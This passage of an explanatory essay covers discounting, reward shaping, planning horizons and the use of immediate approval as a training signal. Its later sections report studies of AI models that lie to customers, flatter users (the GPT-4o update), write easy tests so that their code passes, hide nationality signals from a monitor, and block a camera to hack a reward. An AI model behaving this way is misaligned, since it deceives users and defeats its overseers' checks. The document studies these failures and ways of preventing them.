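10 × γ¹⁰ > 3

which requires a γ above about 0.887. At 0.9 the later reward counts as 3.49 and the agent waits, while at 0.85 it counts as only 1.97. Discounting at a constant rate like this is called exponential discounting.

### Caring less about the future, or looking less far ahead

A low discount factor, γ, can reflect how much later rewards are actually worth. If a promised reward has a 5% chance of disappearing at each step, for example, a γ of 0.95 gives its average value. But a low γ also makes planning easier, because programs that search ahead often stop after about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps if γ is 0.99 and 10 if it is 0.9.

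*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) uses two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor is part of the standard for judging the agent, and the agent can't change it. The planning discount factor is a setting in the agent's calculations, and lowering it doesn't imply that the future matters less.

Someone who sees an agent take a reward of 3 now instead of waiting for 10 can't tell which discount factor led to the choice. Giving the agent more computing time or a better model may help reveal it. An agent that looked only a few steps ahead to save effort may then wait for the 10, while one that cares little about the future will still take the 3.

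### Preferences that reverse as a reward gets closer

Suppose someone can have 50 on one day or 100 ten days later. If γ is 0.95 per day, the 100 is worth 59.9 on the day the 50 is available, so this person waits. They make the same choice a month in advance, because the extra month shrinks both amounts by the same proportion.

People often choose differently. Gul and Pesendorfer cite experimental evidence from 1995 that people prefer a smaller reward if they can have it immediately, but prefer a larger, later one if they have to wait for both. Psychologists often describe this pattern with a formula called hyperbolic discounting:

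V = A / (1 + kD)

V is the present value of a reward of size A after a delay of D, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. With k = 0.2 per day, the values are:

| Choice | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 now or 100 in 10 days | 50 | 33.3 | 50 |
| 50 in 5 days or 100 in 15 days | 25 | 25 | Neither |
| 50 in 30 days or 100 in 40 days | 7.1 | 11.1 | 100 |

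Such a person can lose money by trading with someone who knows this. A month ahead, they would pay 1 to exchange a claim on the 50 for a claim on the 100. When the 50 comes due, they would pay another 1 to change back, leaving them 2 poorer. Economists call such a sure loss a Dutch book, and *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* discusses it as a problem for people whose tastes change.

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) showed that only exponential discounting rules out these reversals. Suppose that in 1956 someone plans how to divide their spending between 1957 and 1958. They will stick to the plan in 1957 only if the two years still have the same relative weight. If w(D) is the weight of a reward D years away, w(1)/w(0) must therefore equal w(2)/w(1), and so on for every later pair. If that ratio is γ and w(0) is 1, then w(D) must be γᴰ. In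 the hyperbolic formula with k = 0.2, the first three ratios are 0.833, 0.857 and 0.875, so the relative weights change as time passes.

This result concerns only weights that depend on how far away a reward is. Strotz points out that someone can care more about drinking champagne on their birthday than on other days. That doesn't make them inconsistent, because the date matters just as much to them a year before as a day before.

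Strotz suspected that most people are born overvaluing rewards that are close in time, and that their upbringing teaches them to discount more evenly. His evidence was mostly everyday observation. In 1974 the psychiatrist George Ainslie reported an experiment in which pigeons could peck a key for a little food immediately, or wait and get more later. Most nearly always pecked. But three of the ten learned to peck a different key beforehand, which prevented the immediate option from becoming available.

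In 1997 the economist David Laibson applied a simpler formula to saving. A reward today has a weight of 1, and a reward D days away has a weight of βδᴰ, where δ is an ordinary discount factor and β, which is below 1, reduces the weight of every later reward or effort. Suppose β is 0.6, δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, and a chore takes effort worth 6 and brings a benefit of 8 the day after. The day before, the chore is worth 0.6 × (8 − 6), or 1.2, so the person plans to do it. On the day, it is worth 0.6 × 8 − 6, or −1.2, so they put it off until the next day, when the same thing happens. Shefrin (2025) describes a similar inconsistency about risk, where people plan to take a chance but change their minds when the time comes.

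Gul and Pesendorfer doubt that such behaviour requires inconsistent preferences. In their theory of self-control, a person's preferences stay the same but resisting an available temptation is unpleasant, so someone can be better off not seeing the dessert menu even if they would have refused dessert.

Steep discounting of the near future can also be a reasonable response to ignorance. Suppose a promised reward might disappear at any moment, but the agent doesn't know how high the risk is. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that if the agent's uncertainty about the risk follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance that the reward survives a delay of D is 1/(1 + kD).

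But an agent that discounts for this reason shouldn't reverse its preference. If both the 50 and the 100 are still on offer after 30 days, the risk is probably low. The 100 then has about a 78% chance of surviving another ten days, compared with 33% on the original curve, so the agent should keep waiting. If it switches to the 50, it is using an out-of-date estimate of the risk.

### Keeping to a plan

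Suppose the person with k = 0.2 has to choose a savings account today. A flexible account lets them withdraw either 50 on day 30 or 100 on day 40. A fixed account pays 70 on day 35 and allows no other withdrawal. If they don't expect their preference to change, they will open the flexible account planning to withdraw the 100, but take the 50 on day 30 instead.

Strotz calls one solution precommitment. The person could pay the bank to block the early withdrawal. At today's values, the 100 is worth 11.1 and the fixed account is worth 8.75, so the block is worth up to about 2.36. Strotz thought people joined Christmas savings clubs for this reason, despite the low interest. He also had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner.

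Precommitment can also favour the present. The US Army used to let volunteers begin their service with a period of leave, which attracted people who wanted the security of the army but didn't want to start yet. A commitment can do harm if circumstances change. If the person loses their job on day 25, for example, they may need the 50. Strotz believed that this kind of uncertainty explains why people don't precommit more often.

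His other solution is consistent planning, in which the person chooses the best plan they will actually carry out. They predict they would take the 50 from the flexible account, which makes that account worth only 7.1 today, so they open the fixed account. This avoids the bank's fee, but they get 70 instead of 100, and they have to predict their own behaviour correctly.

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1978), Shefrin and Thaler objected that economists writing about precommitment, including Strotz, hadn't dealt directly with self-control. The philosopher Edward McClennen makes it central in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), where he defends "resolute choice". A resolute person opens the flexible account, waits on day 30 because that was the plan, and receives the full 100 without paying a fee. Holton's resolutions work by discouraging people from reconsidering, but a resolute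 person can look at the options again and still treat the plan as a reason to wait.

Critics reply that on day 30 the person values the 50 more than the 100, so waiting goes against their own preferences. McClennen argues that people who can carry out their plans do better than people who have to pay to bind themselves or settle for less. This argument works only if the person's preferences on day 30 don't automatically take priority over those they had when they made the plan.

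Strotz saw no neutral way to decide which of a person's preferences over time should count. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, each with his own favourites. His practical suggestion was to trust people's decisions about future dates as long as none of those dates is close. By this standard, the person's judgement is more reliable today than on day 30, when one of the rewards is immediate. If they have learned something by then, such as that the bank is failing, they have a reason to reconsider other than temptation.

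### Rewards for intermediate steps

An agent that discounts exponentially can still fail to reach a distant goal if it collects other rewards along the way. Designers often add such rewards because an agent that receives nothing until it reaches the goal can take a very long time to learn. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated agent to balance on a bicycle and ride to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. If the agent earns 1 for each metre towards the goal and loses nothing for each metre away, a circle that takes it 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back earns 10 every lap. DeepMind (2020) describes a boat-racing agent that was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course and went round in circles instead of finishing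 the race.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

bonus = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. The reason becomes clear from the discounted sum of the bonuses over three steps:

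[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This is called a telescoping sum. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general result for a run of N steps:

total with bonuses = total without bonuses + γᴺ Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

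The potential of the first state can't affect the agent's choices, because the agent is already there. If the task goes on forever and γ is below 1, the term for the final state shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer can set the final potential to 0. In either case, the bonuses change the total for every policy by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. For the bicycle, with no discounting and a potential that rises by 1 for each metre towards the goal, riding 10 metres closer adds 10 and riding 10 metres away subtracts 10, so circling earns no net bonus.

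Other changes to the reward, such as doubling every reward, can also be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation (2022)* identifies all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. The advantage of potentials is that the designer can use them without knowing how the environment works.

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two Q-learning agents, one that receives the bonuses and one that instead starts with every cached value in state s higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both agents change their cached values by the same amounts. They also choose in the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between values. The bonuses therefore work like a first guess, which the agent corrects as it learns. But Wiewiora notes that if the starting values are too low, the time the agent needs to find the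 goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

### Counting a learned preference as progress

The theorem suggests a way to treat learned preferences, such as that of the person who values their car keys because the keys lead to chocolate. Suppose picking up the keys takes one step, getting chocolate worth 10 takes the next, and the task then ends. With γ = 0.9, the trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The person also gets some satisfaction from having the keys.

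If that satisfaction adds a prize of 4.5 each time they pick up the keys, the trip is worth 13.5. But picking up the keys and putting them down forever is worth 4.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 23.7, so they never leave the house.

The satisfaction can instead count as progress, with a potential of 5 for having the keys and 0 for not having them or for finishing the task. Picking up the keys still earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, but putting them down now loses 5. Together, the two steps are worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. The trip is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 9, the same as without any bonus.

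| Plan | No bonus | Keys as a prize | Keys as progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the chocolate | 9 | 13.5 | 9 |
| Pick up and put down the keys forever | 0 | 23.7 | 0 |
| Drive to a shop that has run out | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

If an agent is rewarded for satisfying a preference for its own sake, it has a reason to drive to a shop even when the shop is empty. Counting satisfaction as progress avoids this, because it encourages the agent early in the trip without adding to the trip's total value.

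### Where the theorem's conditions fail

The guarantee no longer holds if a task can end in states with different potentials. Grześ gives an example in which an agent starts from a state with a potential of 0 and can reach one of two endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the bonus, the endings are worth 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

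Setting the potential to 0 wherever a run ends solves this. Programmers can easily overlook it when they stop every run after a fixed number of steps, because a run can then end in any state. If the task stopped while the person was holding the keys, they would keep the 4.5 instead of losing it later.

The theorem is also about the best policy, which a limited agent may not find. Suppose the potentials equal the true values, 9 at home without the keys and 10 with them. Picking up the keys then earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and staying put earns 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9. An agent that looks only at the next reward correctly picks up the keys, so with accurate potentials it doesn't need to plan.

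But if the shop runs out and the potentials stay the same, this agent still picks up the keys. An agent that looked further ahead would calculate −9 for both driving to the shop and staying at home forever, so the outdated potentials would give it no reason to go. The theorem's guarantee therefore helps agents that look far enough ahead or keep learning, but not those that act on the bonus alone. Limited agents can benefit from breaking the rule, since a solution to the optimal reward problem can change their long-run behaviour for the better.

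The bonus must also use the same γ as the agent. If the agent discounts hyperbolically, the ratio between the weights of successive steps keeps changing, so no single γ makes the potentials cancel. Exponential discounting keeps this ratio constant, which makes the bonuses harmless and also keeps plans consistent.

A preference that grows stronger with use creates another difficulty, because its potential changes. Grześ notes that learning can still work with changing potentials under fairly mild conditions. For the terms in the telescoping sum to cancel, the agent has to subtract the same number when it leaves a state that it added when it arrived.

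### Planning over a shorter horizon than one cares about

Jiang and colleagues show that an agent that cares about long-term reward can do better by planning less far ahead when it has learned its model from limited experience. Suppose the agent can take a sure reward of 8 now or follow any of 1,000 long plans, each of which is really worth 5. Its estimates of the plans' values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking plan will typically appear to be worth about 11.5, so the agent chooses it and gets 5, whereas an agent that ignored distant rewards would have taken the 8.

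Jiang and colleagues measure an agent's loss by comparing its policy with the best possible one. They judge both policies in the real environment, using the evaluation discount factor, γₑ. If the agent knows the rewards and has tried every action in every state n times, then with probability at least 1 − δ

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n]

Here γ is the planning discount factor, R is the largest possible reward, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Π is the number of policies that could be best at that γ, depending on where the actions lead. The first term bounds the loss from neglecting later rewards, and it falls to 0 as γ rises to γₑ. The second term bounds the loss from errors in the model, and it grows with γ but shrinks as the agent gathers data. An intermediate γ can therefore give the lowest total bound, and that γ rises with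 more data.

The number of policies that can be best, Π, links this result to the case for simple rules. If γ is 0 and no rewards tie, the only policy that can be best is to take the largest immediate reward, and mistakes about what happens next can't change that. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be best once γ is high enough (unless every state offers the same top reward), so there are many more ways for errors in the model to lead to the wrong policy. A short horizon biases the agent's estimates but reduces their variance.

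The formula is too loose to set γ in practice. If γₑ is 0.99 and γ is 0.5, its limit on the loss is 98 times the largest reward before counting the model's errors, and no loss can exceed 100 times that reward. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. The agents built their models from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. With γₑ at 0.99, the best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65. That corresponds to a planning horizon of fewer than 3 steps, although the agents were evaluated over a horizon of about 100 steps.

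Those numbers may not apply elsewhere. In the random environments, each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, so early choices probably had few lasting effects. Saving for retirement and looking after one's health are different, because the main rewards of acting now come decades later.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a program with an accurate model of a problem too large to search completely. It sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before acting. An intermediate planning depth worked best at each sample size, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. Incomplete search thus affected planning much like an inaccurate model did. When both the model and the search are good enough, planning less far ahead saves effort, but it may reduce reward and cannot increase it. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang,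 Singh and Tewari, examines which features of the rewards and the environment limit that loss.

An agent can choose its planning horizon by testing several on held-out data. Jiang and colleagues divided the data into three parts, planned with a model learned from two of them, and judged the resulting policy with a model learned from the third. They repeated this for each part and each candidate γ. No fixed γ worked well for every amount of data, but this method came close to the best γ for each amount. However, a small test set can make short-sighted policies look better than they are.

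### What each view can take from these results

One reason to act on learned preferences is that an agent with accurate potentials needs to look only one step ahead. Jiang and colleagues' results also support doing so, because an agent with a poor model may do worse by planning far ahead than by choosing what is immediately attractive. Neither result supports relying on a preference that is out of date.

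Defenders of planning can use the reward-shaping theorem to let learned preferences guide an agent's search without changing which policy is best, because the preferences' contribution cancels out. They do have to accept that planning further ahead isn't always better. But they can still evaluate policies with a discount factor close to 1 while the agent plans over a short horizon, and lengthen that horizon as the agent's model improves.

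If an agent is to choose between habit and planning each time, it needs to consider how accurate its model is. Keramati and colleagues' rule tends to favor planning in new situations, where the model is least accurate. An agent could correct for this by using experience it had set aside to test how far ahead it should plan. It might then plan ten steps ahead in a familiar place and only two in an unfamiliar one.

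On the view that some learned preferences are the agent's values, the guitarist's enjoyment belongs in the reward itself if she loves music for its own sake. Treating it as a potential would cancel it out and leave her with no reason to play once the admiration had gone. The theorem can't show which preferences are values, since it starts from a reward that someone has already chosen. But it does show why the choice matters, because a preference that counts as a reward can justify repeating an action forever, which may be acceptable for playing music but not for picking up car keys.

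## Immediate approval as a stand-in for later outcomes

Developers of chatbots and social media feeds rarely find out whether a reply or post helped anyone, so they often use people's immediate reactions as the reward. A household robot trained this way would get its reward when its owner smiled at being served juice, even if the juice damaged the owner's teeth.

Language models learn from such reactions through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and say which they prefer. Training then makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that this works well when people can judge success at once, as with code that runs or doesn't. It works less well for advice about a career or a marriage.

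### Feedback before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained language models to advise simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the assistant could see the prices and features of three products. The customer needed one particular feature and had to ask about it. The researchers scored each conversation by how much it actually helped the customer:

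- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the feature
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product had the feature

A customer who pays 500 for a suitable television when another costs 400 therefore scores 0.8.

A larger language model simulated the customers and picked which of two conversations it preferred. When it judged the conversations immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the actual benefit fell, eventually below zero in the shopping task. In one case, the assistant told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the available televisions had that resolution, when none did.

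Suppose an honest assistant admits this, and the disappointed customer rates it 3 out of 5 and buys nothing. A dishonest assistant gets 5 out of 5 and sells a useless television. Training on these ratings favours the lie, although the honest conversation scores 0 for benefit and the dishonest one scores −1.

Liang and colleagues explain that an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, which the assistant can influence. They instead simulate the customer's decision and its consequences, and then ask for the rating. The simulation may be wrong, but it doesn't use the assistant's claims to determine the consequences, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. With this training, both satisfaction and actual benefit rose.

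The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people recruited online. Participants questioned an assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
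| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants. But the study used pre-written replies in ten shopping scenarios, and the later outcome was a message that arrived within minutes. Simulating whether a television has 8K resolution is much easier than simulating how a change of career will turn out. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations.

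### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse doubtful ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

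Users in small trials had liked the new version. Some expert testers had said its behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. The company changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for flattery before each launch and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay its release. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported that flattering replies to prompts designed to elicit them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. Removing flattery can lower approval. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when the assistant was too affirming and again when it became cold.

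### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies mostly rank posts by users' behaviour, such as replies, reposts and time spent watching, rather than by ratings. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared this kind of ranking with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm had chosen and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then said, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

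Users rated the algorithm's posts slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm also favoured posts that expressed anger and hostility towards the other political side. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so time spent was a poor guide to whether people wanted the political posts.

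The researchers also simulated a feed of the posts each user said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, mainly because it had fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. The simulation could choose from only about 20 posts per user, so a real feed built this way might look different. Asking people what they want also doesn't reveal what is good for them or for anyone else in the long run.

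Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a well-meaning company could make this mistake. A host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps may refill it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In their model, a user looks at a series of items, each worth v on average while the user is interested. Spending the same time elsewhere would be worth W. After each item, the user remains interested with probability q. Once the interest has gone, impulse can still carry the user on to another item, with probability p each time. If the user visits at all, the averages are

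items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user stays away if the expected net benefit is negative. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9:

| Chance that impulse carries the user on (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stops visiting) | 0 |

The company sees visits get longer and longer until the user suddenly leaves for good. It could also have lengthened visits from 10 items to 14 by making the content more interesting, which means raising q to about 0.929 while keeping p at 0. The net benefit would then be 7. Visits are equally long in both cases, so the company can't tell from their length whether the benefit is 1 or 7.

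In this model, increasing the impulsive appeal of content can benefit users up to a point if more tempting content is also more valuable. The model is theoretical, and its users know on average how much they will benefit from a visit, but real users may not know this.

### Advice that people follow

Developers might judge how useful a chatbot's advice is by whether people follow it, as well as by how they rate it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether following advice is associated with lasting benefit. They randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about either a personal issue (health, career or relationships) or, in the control group, hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the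 control group.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue had slightly lower well-being than those who had chatted about hobbies. By the follow-up, the boost from talking about hobbies had faded, and the researchers detected no difference. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed it may simply have been more motivated to change, or have wanted to give the researchers good news.

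The results also complicate the idea that feeling worse at first is a sign of good advice. Talking about a problem was less pleasant than talking about hobbies, but it didn't lead to greater well-being later. The study covered only one conversation with a 2024 model, so it provides little evidence about months of regular use. It also relied on participants' own reports of whether they had followed the advice.

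Anderson and colleagues cite this study in arguing that developers should offer an optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Developers would measure users' approval during a conversation and, afterwards, outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals. Users could choose an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks problems through with them, or one that challenges them. The assistant would have to explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it.

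Training for well-being would reward assistants for saying unwelcome things when they are useful. But Luettgau and colleagues found only that one existing model's advice had no detectable lasting advantage over a chat about hobbies. Their findings don't show that training for well-being would do better, and nobody can train for it without a way to measure it.

### Predicting later outcomes from early signals

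Supporters of early feedback argue that later outcomes are too slow and noisy to use on their own. Someone's well-being next month depends on their work, family and health, so one conversation may have only a tiny effect on it. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher needs about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about 6,300 in each group. When an assistant produces hundreds of replies, it is also hard to tell which of them helped.

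The economist Susan Athey and her colleagues proposed a compromise called the surrogate index, which uses several early signals to predict a later outcome. Researchers first use past data to learn how the signals relate to the outcome:

index = E[ later outcome | early signals, facts known beforehand ]

They then run a short experiment and compare the groups' average index. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, reports that practitioners also use the term for simpler estimates, such as an early effect multiplied by a conversion factor.

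Suppose 80% of a streaming service's frequent early users still subscribe after a year, compared with 50% of other users. A new design raises the share of frequent early users from 40% to 50%. The index predicts that the share of all users who still subscribe after a year will rise from 62% to 65%.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind such a prediction. The groups in the experiment must be comparable, as they are if the company assigns people at random, and the early signals must relate to the later outcome as they did in the past data. The key assumption, surrogacy, is that once researchers account for the early signals and the facts known beforehand, knowing which design a person used doesn't help predict the later outcome.

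Surrogacy fails if the new design increases use by playing videos automatically and people come to resent it. If only 70% of frequent users then stay, total retention falls to 60%, although the index predicted 65%. The index can also mislead if an unmeasured trait affects both the early signals and the later outcome. For example, loyal customers may watch more and also stay longer, which makes watching appear to increase retention more than it does. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that in such cases a change can increase early engagement while reducing the number of people who stay.

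The index has still worked fairly well in business. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix and found that predictions from the first 14 days led to the same statistical conclusion as results after 63 days about 95% of the time. But in one comparison the index identified only 79% of the changes that had a clear benefit after 63 days, and in another only 65%. High overall agreement is easier to achieve if most changes have no detectable effect.

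Combining early signals can also work better than pursuing a single one. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from an index of early signals closely matched the actual effect on 18-month revenue after the first month. Choosing which customers to target by their revenue over the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the company's existing approach.

Predicting next year's revenue is easier than predicting whether someone's life will go well. Training a system to raise an index of early signals is riskier than using the index to compare a few designs, because the system may raise the signals in ways that were rare in the past data. The signals may then predict the outcome less well.

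### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that rewarding very capable agents for actual outcomes can be dangerous, even when there is time to wait for those outcomes, because an agent may learn to get results in ways its overseer doesn't understand. They are particularly concerned about reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want, through several steps that look harmless on their own.

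Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the discounted total of all its rewards. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains it to maximise only

reward now + approval

where approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off in the future, but only if the overseer can see why they are worth doing. It has no reason to prepare a trick for a later step, because later rewards don't affect what it learns about the present one. The approval resembles a shaping bonus, but MONA doesn't require it to cancel out over time.

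The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so its programs passed them and did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs.
- A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
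- A simulated agent had to push one box into a hole, which ended the task if a camera saw it. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera with one box so that it could score with both. With MONA, it pushed in a single box.

The researchers designed these tasks to make cheating possible, so the results show that the method can work but don't measure how often agents would cheat elsewhere. In the box task, they added errors to the overseer's judgements. Planning one step ahead worked less reliably when the errors were large, but an agent that planned somewhat further could still do the task without cheating.

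MONA can make an agent less capable, because the overseer may reject a good action that they don't understand. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, experts first thought one of its moves was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss of capability. In early 2025, they recommended that developers not yet use MONA on current systems, whose mistakes they considered easier to detect and correct.

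Liang and colleagues want evaluators to judge outcomes because an assistant can manipulate their predictions, while Farquhar and colleagues prefer to rely on an overseer's predictions because an agent can manipulate outcomes. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement in the loan task with the results of a separate, fixed model's decisions. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone, and the fixed model responded to that signal. Simulating outcomes therefore isn't safe if the agent can influence the simulation in ways the overseer doesn't notice.

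MONA doesn't solve the problem that Liang and colleagues studied, because an assistant can flatter someone in a single reply, and if the overseer likes flattery, MONA rewards it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining MONA with better ways of judging individual actions. Feedback after the outcome seems more useful when the result is easy to verify, such as a television's resolution, while relying on the overseer's foresight seems safer when an agent has many steps in which to arrange a result that only looks good.

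### Preferences after reflection

Overseers can give better approval if they think for longer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that an assistant should act on a person's short-term preferences on reflection, meaning what the person would want it to do next if they had a long time to think about it. Farquhar and colleagues think his earlier proposal for agents that seek approval has a similar aim to theirs.

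By analogy, a chess program's long-term preference is to win, and its short-term preference is the move its network suggests immediately. Its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after a very long search. That preference is still about the next move, but it takes the rest of the game into account. With unlimited reflection, the program would rate each move by the true chance of winning after playing it.

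The household robot's owner may want juice when they wake up but prefer water after thinking about what their dentist said. Under Christiano's proposal, the robot should bring water because the owner would choose it after reflection, not because the robot has its own goal of protecting the owner's teeth. If the owner has thought about it and still wants juice, the robot should bring juice.

Judging an action by what someone would want after unlimited thought avoids treating a quick thumbs-up as a considered judgement, and it leaves the person in charge of what happens next. But nobody can observe what that person would want. Developers could give people more time, better information or arguments from both sides before asking for their approval, but people might reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first. They might also approve of something after careful thought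 and still be wrong about its effects.
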